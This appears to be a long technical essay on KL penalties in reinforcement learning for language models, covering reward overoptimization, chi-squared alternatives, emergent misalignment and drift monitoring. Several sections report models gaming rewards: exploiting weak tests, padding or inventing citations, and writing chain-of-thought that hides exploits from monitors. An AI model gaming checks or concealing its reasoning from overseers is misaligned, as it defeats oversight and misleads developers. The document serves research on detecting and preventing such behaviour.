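The evidence on resets does not settle what staying close to the earlier model protects. The usual argument for staying close, which Ziegler and colleagues gave for their KL penalty, is that a reward model should be accurate on answers like those it was trained on. The reference model, or one like it, has usually written those answers, and a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model mostly writes similar ones. So when that policy's proxy reward goes up, its true reward should go up too, and at worst the policy should behave about as well as the reference model.

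A policy that stays close to the reference model still gains nothing if its reward model was trained on too little data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

A good reward model also makes mistakes about ordinary answers, and the KL penalty doesn't correct them because it only discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that if two samples are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy favors the worse one whenever its proxy reward is higher.

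### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves away from the earlier model. As in the Reddit experiment on resets, a "gold" reward model, here with 6 billion parameters, stood in for human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train and test smaller proxy reward models. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern called overoptimization.

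With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and b is smaller for larger reward models. After its peak, quality falls back to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n sampling and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the outputs are worse than the starting model's.

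The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar proxy score, so no single KL limit is safe for every method.

These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the earlier model. The penalty made the score level off sooner, as stopping training early would. At the same distance, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it held everywhere, a KL penalty would just set a stopping point, and developers would still need some measure of true reward to choose it well.

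Later work extended the curve and weakened the claim about distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score, so overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research for often taking the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, policies with a moving reference model got better ratings at the same KL divergence from the original, so the route a policy takes can matter as well as the distance.

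Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any gain in proxy reward is real, however hard the policy optimizes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality.

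### Rare answers with enormous scores

Some kinds of error can defeat a KL penalty even when the policy has hardly moved. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this from three premises:

1. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error.
2. Over the reference model's answers, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.
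3. The true reward is light-tailed, so extreme values are much rarer.

Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Because they diverge so little, their true reward is almost the same as the reference model's.

Such a policy usually answers like the reference model, but very rarely gives an answer whose reward has an enormous error. That answer raises the average reward by its probability times its score, but raises the KL divergence by only its probability times the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the policy than under the reference model.

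Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference model, and the policy raises this chance to 1/t^0.8. The last column gives the smallest divergence needed for the same gain if errors had a light-tailed distribution, here an exponential with mean 1.

| Error threshold t | Share of the policy's answers above t | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence with light tails (nats) |
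|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 21 |

When the reward's errors have heavy tails, the gain in measured reward grows while the divergence from the earlier model shrinks. If those errors are unrelated to quality, none of the gain reflects better quality. No value of β prevents this, because the penalty is β times the divergence, which is close to zero.

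By contrast, if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty far enough would always increase it.

To see which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly bell-shaped, with no sign of heavy tails. It was unclear whether its scores for random strings of tokens had heavy tails. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would have added 13.35 nats of divergence from the earlier model and raised the average reward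 by less than 0.03. With that much divergence, best-of-n sampling could pick the best of more than a million answers.

These measurements make the catastrophic case unlikely for those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. They don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, which light tails and independence should have prevented. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice. In their example, errors occur only on answers of middling quality, and the highest proxy scores go to middling answers whose errors raise their scores. Strong optimization then brings no gain in true reward, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

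The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It also doesn't apply to rewards with an upper limit, such as a win reward of 0 or 1 or a capped claim ratio. A policy can still exploit a bounded reward, but one extreme answer can't make up for thousands of ordinary ones. Limits cause problems if the true reward varies enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge losses if developers clipped its reward.

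### When the reference model is an imitation

The argument for closeness also assumes that the reference model's behavior is acceptable. That model usually imitates people whose behavior developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a new model can stay close to the imitation without staying close to how those people would behave.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action. The imitator can't rule it out, so it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the usual measure of imitation, the imitator is only 0.001 nats from the person. A policy that takes the action half the time is 2.8 nats from the imitator, well within the limits that Ziegler and colleagues used. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because the person never takes that action.

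Better imitation doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that the person always acts normally. Another is that the person acts normally until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator gives the second less weight only because it is more complex.

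If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives such explanations about a millionth of its total weight. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

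They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a pretrained language model, as the reference model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral also played the student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the policy for positive replies. They found a fixed penalty hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the policy learned to produce empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral also predicted more silence once both sides had been silent for a few turns. With 10 nats, the policy did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained model's teaching better in 88.7 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat policy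 and 84.7 percent with the 10-nat policy.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average KL divergence per token was lower, but empty turns were at least as common. KL divergence per token can therefore be low even when behavior has changed completely. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total KL divergence.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and the reward was a crude measure of teaching. The theory is that near-optimal behavior is simple in general, whereas in this experiment silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded.

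One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one such explanation gives an action zero probability, a policy with finite divergence from the imitator can't take that action. Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for language models, and a policy anchored to it would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

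### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL penalty is weak against rare answers because it takes the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average over the policy's answers of (policy probability / reference probability − 1)

An answer that is 22,000 times as probable as before has a log ratio of 10 but a chi-squared term of about 22,000. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.012 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 400,000.

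*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. The paper defines a proxy as reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a mediocre improvement in true reward is not hacking, and neither is a bad result from a proxy that had no positive correlation with the true reward to begin with.

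With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy gains 1 standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse than the reference. The formula rules out hacking whenever this bound is positive, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy will make it positive.

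Their second change is that the divergence compares how often each policy reaches each situation (its occupancy measure), whereas an ordinary penalty compares the policies' actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

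The table gives each method's true reward at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the chatbot test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
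| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. For glucose control, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing situations, and chi-squared added little. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the best penalty strength, which developers usually can't do. However, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

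### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same idea to learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^(1/β), or 22,026 at β = 0.1. Under χPO's combined KL and χ² penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11 at the same β.

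One of their examples shows why this helps when data are missing. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time, with a true reward of 0.5. It gives an excellent answer (reward 1) and a terrible one (reward 0) 5 percent of the time each, and otherwise writes answers worth 0. The comparison data happen to include neither of the rare answers, so the method can't tell them apart and may confuse the two. If it does, the results at β = 0.1 are as follows:

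| Policy | Decent answer | Terrible answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

The same β restrains DPO much less than χPO. Raising it to 0.5 would bring DPO's average back to 0.33, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems no β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee.

They compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate against a baseline, in percent.

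| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO better tolerates long training and a badly chosen β. This is useful when developers can't measure true reward, but it is weak evidence that a well-tuned χPO model would be better than a well-tuned DPO model.

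The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a network able to represent the best policy, and it only ensures results close to those of policies that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee if preferences can form cycles. A penalty that stops terrible rare answers from becoming common also holds back excellent rare ones. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to strong regularization in general. It restricts the direction of each weight update to a trusted set instead of penalizing distance, and reports a substantial delay in reward hacking.

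### Narrow harmful training and broad misbehavior

Staying close to the earlier model might also limit unwanted changes that nobody rewarded. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It usually comes from imitating bad examples, not from exploiting a reward, so researchers can use it to test whether a KL penalty limits drift in general.

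Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
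|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment on every dataset. It also removed 31 to 62 percent of the narrow behavior that the data were meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, since a company that offers fine-tuning may want to let customers teach unusual but fairly harmless behavior. The penalty compared the two models on the training examples themselves, so it directly hindered learning from them.

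The penalty had mixed effects on harmless tasks. The researchers wrote algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Models given ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38 percent of them, while models trained with the penalty solved at most 1 percent, no more than the untrained model. On questions in Faroese, a language that models rarely see, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without it. This may be because the original model was confidently wrong about the symbols, as at the critical tokens in Vassoyan and colleagues' addition task, but only uncertain about Faroese. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty and to 87.7 percent with one.

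A different defense preserved more of the learning. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5 percent ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94 percent and left the narrow behavior intact, but the resulting models gave incoherent answers more often than those trained with the KL penalty. Most of these results come from single runs.

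The protection may not last. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that even a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread. They argue that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment because general misalignment takes smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. If so, the penalty keeps the model away from general misalignment while it is applied, but doesn't make it harder to reach once the penalty is removed.

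Stopping training early may achieve much of the same effect as a KL penalty, as it did for Gao and colleagues. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters. Broad misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In a second set of experiments, on medical data, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases. Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping among their five defenses, so it is unclear how much a KL penalty adds beyond it.

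Small details of the data can change such results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples reversed the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect disappeared once the good and bad examples had similar lengths. A defense may therefore work on one dataset partly because of that dataset's accidental features.

### When closeness helps

A KL penalty helps most when the policy can easily exploit the reward, but only with answers that are very unlikely under the reference model, typically nonsense that scores well. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty helped much more when the reward came from an exploitable judge than when it came from a program that checked answers. The penalty offers little protection when the exploit is something the reference model already does fairly often, such as padding or flattery, or when it is a simple pattern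 that becomes likely once it has begun.

The reward should also have either an upper limit or errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. Developers can enforce a limit, but they can't easily check for independence, because that requires knowing the true reward.

The desired behavior must also be reasonably likely under the reference model. Otherwise, a penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also stop learning, as it did with the swapped symbols. For agents, distance from the reference model should be measured over the whole interaction and the situations it leads to, since many small deviations can add up to a large one.

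If a task requires the policy to move far from the reference model, developers can update the reward model instead of restricting the policy. They would collect new comparisons of the policy's own answers and retrain the reward model on them at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages this way would add b · d · log k to the final gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across stages. No experiment supports this calculation. The new comparisons keep the proxy accurate on the answers the policy now writes, but each round needs more human judgments.

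## How an anchor can hide a change in behavior

Retraining the reward model at intervals works only if developers notice how the policy has changed, but during training they mostly watch averages. The KL divergence, the win rate and the count of supported claims can all stay steady while the policy learns an unwanted behavior.

### A large change on a few prompts

Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the policy now always does something the reference model would do once in 10,000 attempts. For example, it might invent a citation whenever it is asked about an obscure court case. The KL divergence on such a prompt is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, but if nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is only 0.009 nats.

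Harmless changes can easily produce about the same average. If every answer involves a choice between two equally good wordings, and the policy now picks the first 57 percent of the time instead of 50, the divergence is 0.010 nats.

For a behavior that has become certain, the average is the share of affected prompts times the logarithm of how unlikely the behavior used to be:

| Share of prompts affected | Earlier probability of the behavior | Divergence on those prompts (nats) | Average divergence (nats) |
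|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.092 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 0.028 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.00009 |

The third behavior was 100 million times less likely than the second before training, but its average is only three times as high.

In a real run, the policy's other answers change too, and sampling noise hides the rare change. If log ratios elsewhere average 5 nats with a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of the mean from 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.03 nats, more than three times the rare change's effect on that mean.

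The penalty applies to each answer separately, so at β = 0.1 an affected answer loses 0.92 points of reward however rare its prompt is. If the behavior earns 1 extra point, the best policy shows it 69 percent of the time on those prompts, and nearly always at β = 0.05. A controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, which adjusts β to hold the average divergence at a target, would barely change β in response.

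Developers can find such changes by breaking the divergence down by prompt, comparing topics, and reading the answers with the highest log ratios. The sample has to include affected prompts. If they make up one in a thousand prompts, it takes about 3,000 random prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and if they make up one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000. Breaking the divergence down by token also helps, because a total of 9.2 nats may not stand out in a long answer. A changed decision often concentrates its divergence in a few tokens, while a change of style spreads it over hundreds. A high log ratio only shows that a behavior is new, so somebody has to read the answer to judge whether it is bad.

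A behavior that disappears is harder to find. Suppose the reference model mentioned a drug interaction in 20 percent of its answers to a medical question, and the policy never does. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is 0.22 nats, and none of the policy's answers looks unusual. Developers would have to check which of the reference model's answers have become improbable under the policy, in effect measuring the divergence in the other direction.

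### What the judge and the prompts leave out

Rare failures are even harder to detect in a win rate. If a policy that wins 70 percent of its comparisons starts losing every comparison on one prompt in a thousand, its win rate drops by about 0.07 percentage points, well below the standard error of 1.4 points for 1,000 comparisons.

Even a common failure can go unnoticed if something else improves. Suppose the policy starts to refuse reasonable requests on a tenth of the prompts, and its win rate there falls from 60 to 15 percent. If better-organized answers raise its win rate on the other prompts from 60 to 65 percent, the overall win rate is still 60 percent. Separate win rates for each topic would reveal the problem.

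A breakdown of the results doesn't help if the judge isn't shown the changed behavior. A judge that reads only final answers gives two policies the same win rate if their answers are the same, even if their reasoning or tool use differs. The judge may also miss changes in the text it does read. For example, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a policy on a judge's rating of overall quality, and it kept its AlpacaEval score while its long answers became less accurate. If both models and the judge share an error, comparing the models won't reveal it.

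The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a comparison limited to prompts like the training data can easily miss a change that appears on other prompts. In research on emergent misalignment that Kaczér and colleagues review, a model trained on code with hidden vulnerabilities later suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Some harmless-looking training data, such as expressions of unpopular aesthetic preferences, also caused such effects.

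Tests that score each answer on its own against a fixed standard avoid some of these problems, because the policy's score doesn't depend on how good the reference answer was. Developers give both models the same questions and score the answers with an answer key, a program that runs code, or a verifier that checks claims against documents. The tests should also cover abilities that the training was not meant to change.

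In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested models this way. They trained each model on one task and tested it on several others, including two sets of safety prompts, because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate a larger model's correct answers to general-knowledge questions, its score on that task rose 11.1 points, but its scores on the other tests fell by an average of 38.5 points.

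Fixed tests cover only what their designers thought of, though, so it helps to use them with the KL breakdown, which can reveal a change nobody predicted.

### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, often with another language model. A KL penalty normally covers the reasoning tokens too, so it pushes the policy's written reasoning toward the reference model's, even after the policy has learned to act differently.

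Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied this effect at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) They trained open models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2 percent of the time. Any program that passed the tests earned the reward, even if it did so by exploiting weaknesses in them. The instructions described these weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so with or without a KL penalty.

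The penalty changed the reasoning that the models wrote before their output. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match the output, for instance if the model appears to work honestly on the problem and then submits an exploit. For Olmo-3-32B, trained with three random seeds, a language-model monitor found the reasoning consistently less faithful with the penalty than without it. For Qwen-2.5-32B, trained with one seed, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

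The penalty was weak, contributing about 2 to 3 percent of the loss with β at 0.02. But a weak penalty can have a large effect if no other reward opposes it. Suppose the reference model would write a sentence planning the exploit once in 10,000 attempts. If the penalty were simply subtracted from the reward, including that sentence would lower the reward by 0.02 × ln(10,000), or about 0.18 points. A successful exploit earned 4 points in these experiments, so the policy would keep the sentence if it couldn't find the exploit without it. Otherwise, dropping the sentence would raise the reward by 0.18 points, and the policy would still earn the 4 points for the exploit.

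Golechha and colleagues favor essentially this explanation. They suggest that the model could describe the exploit but that the penalty makes the words describing it less likely. This explanation requires exploits that a model can find without written reasoning, and these seem to be common. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several sets of tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning.

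Three results support the explanation:

- The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than in a run that rewarded faithful reasoning.
- Applying the penalty only to output tokens roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.
- Subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, while keeping the KL penalty, made the reasoning almost completely faithful. In the example above, 0.5 points would easily outweigh the 0.18 that the policy saves by leaving out the sentence.

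The second result also shows that direct pressure on the reasoning is not the whole cause. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, suggests that pressure on the output may also contribute. In its experiments, a model penalized for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, possibly because the same network produces both.

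Golechha and colleagues also consider three other explanations. First, the starting model may have a strong habit of writing about honest problem-solving. This could account for Qwen's 70 percent without a penalty, but not for the Olmo results, because Olmo described its exploits when there was no penalty. Second, the model may have memorized the exploits, since the same three worked on nearly every problem. But the Olmo runs without a penalty had the same three exploits and still produced faithful reasoning. Third, the model may find the exploit through internal computation that never appears in the text. The researchers find this hard to distinguish from memorization, though it would not explain why removing the penalty from the reasoning made such a difference.

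Reinforcement learning may also leave gaps in the reasoning for other reasons. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a 7-billion-parameter model learned simple biases in a loan-approval task, such as approving every Canadian applicant, but rarely mentioned nationality as a factor in its decisions. The study wasn't about KL penalties, so it doesn't show how much a penalty adds to these gaps.

On other tests, the models with faithful reasoning showed misaligned behavior about three times as often as the models with unfaithful reasoning. The KL penalty alone can't explain this difference. Although the penalty greatly reduced broad misalignment in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behavior here was also high in the run that combined it with a reward for faithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons openly about exploiting tests may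 learn the misbehavior more deeply and carry it into other situations. If so, developers must choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that misbehaves less widely.

The researchers describe the work as preliminary. It used two models of similar size and three simple exploits that worked throughout training, and the Qwen results come from only one seed. It is unclear how many leading companies use a KL penalty in training, and many open-weight developers have dropped it for tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding faithful reasoning could also backfire, because the policy might learn to satisfy the monitor instead of describing what it does.

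Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small, non-production training run in which a different penalty accidentally affected the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Both cases put pressure on the reasoning, but only Google's included a penalty for misbehavior. A KL penalty is meant to keep the text readable and close to the original model's, so developers may not think of it as training the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues argue that companies claiming not to train on their models' reasoning should also report indirect pressures like this one.

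Measuring the divergence separately for reasoning and output gives developers a warning sign. If a policy's outputs have changed a lot while its reasoning still looks like the reference model's, the reasoning may no longer describe how the policy gets its results. Developers can then compare the reasoning with the output in individual answers, as the researchers' monitor did. A single total would understate the change in outputs, because the unchanged reasoning keeps it low.

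### Many short steps

Resetting the reference makes a steady KL reading even less informative. After each reset, KL measures only the change since that reset, so the policy can stay close to its reference in every stage and still end up far from the original model.

Suppose a policy's output is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts only the mean. A shift of m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats. After ten such shifts in the same direction, the divergences measured between each policy and the one before it add up to 5 nats, but the final policy is 10²/2, or 50 nats, from the original.

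After the first step, 16 percent of the original policy's outputs still lie above the new mean, but after the tenth only about one in 10²³ do.

The direction of each step matters as much as its size. If the output consists of ten independent numbers and each step shifts a different one, the total is 5 nats. If the steps alternate forward and backward, the policy ends where it began. Each stage's reading is the same in all three cases.

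The same thing happens in the earlier example of resets with two possible answers, where four stages at β = 0.5 raised the better answer's probability from 1 to 97 percent:

| Stage | Probability of the better answer at the end | Divergence from the start of the stage (nats) | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
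| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The reading for the fourth stage is low, even though the policy ends that stage further from the original than ever. The policy improved in this case, but the readings would be the same if the reward model had preferred the worse answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 26 intervals between resets. With a movement of 0.5 nats per interval (an invented figure), the bell-curve model would put the final policy 13 nats from the original if the steps were unrelated to one another, and 338 nats away if they all went in the same direction.

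Tests have the same problem if developers compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose a harmful behavior starts at 1 percent of answers and becomes 20 percent more common with each stage. The first stage raises it to 1.2 percent, an increase that a test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss. After ten stages the rate is 6.2 percent, and the same test would almost certainly detect the difference from the original model.

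Developers can solve this by keeping the original model for measurement after the training reference has moved. This lets them see how far the policy has gone without restricting it. Keeping the original model in the penalty, as He and colleagues do, also limits how far the policy can go. For measurement alone, the original model only has to compute the probability of a sample of the policy's answers every few hundred steps, which requires far less computation than writing its own answers. Developers need to record its scores on fixed tests only once, unless the tests change.

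### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

Researchers studying forgetting have used this kind of measurement to find drift that performance on the new task did not show. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some by imitating worked answers and others by GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models' older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by imitation had lost much more of their older abilities.

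To find out what predicts the loss, the researchers used a small image classifier that they could train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognize clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it only to distinguish odd from even digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many different policies were equally correct. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against the divergence from the starting model, the results from all the training methods fell on a single curve.

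They compared this measure with several others by how much of the variation in forgetting each explained:

| Measure of change | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
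| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert's textbook cites therefore comes from the image classifier. For the language models, it was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier estimates. Still, the divergence they measured only on the new task predicted losses on tasks that weren't part of the training. That makes it useful when developers don't know which old abilities to test.

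The divergence also predicted which training data would cause the least forgetting. The researchers could calculate which correct labels for the classifier required the smallest divergence from the starting model. Training the classifier to imitate these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning thus seems to come from staying close to the starting model, not from the rewards themselves.

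A policy trained by reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model even without a penalty, because it learns from its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25 percent of the time, using several different solutions. Discarding its wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their existing proportions gives the closest policy that is always right, which is ln 4, or 1.4 nats, from the original. If the model instead learns to imitate one particular solution that it would have written once in 1,000 attempts, it moves 6.9 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the closest fully correct policy, under simplifying assumptions that real language models don't meet.

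*Retaining by Doing* confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The table shows the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, after training on each of three tasks. Negative numbers are small gains.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
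| Qwen 7B, imitation | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Chen, Razin and colleagues then trained with β at 0.05 and at zero. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar either way, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. So in most cases the penalty was not what preserved the older skills. Imitation also caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and learned from the correct ones. Imitating only the original model's correct answers was not enough to keep forgetting that low.

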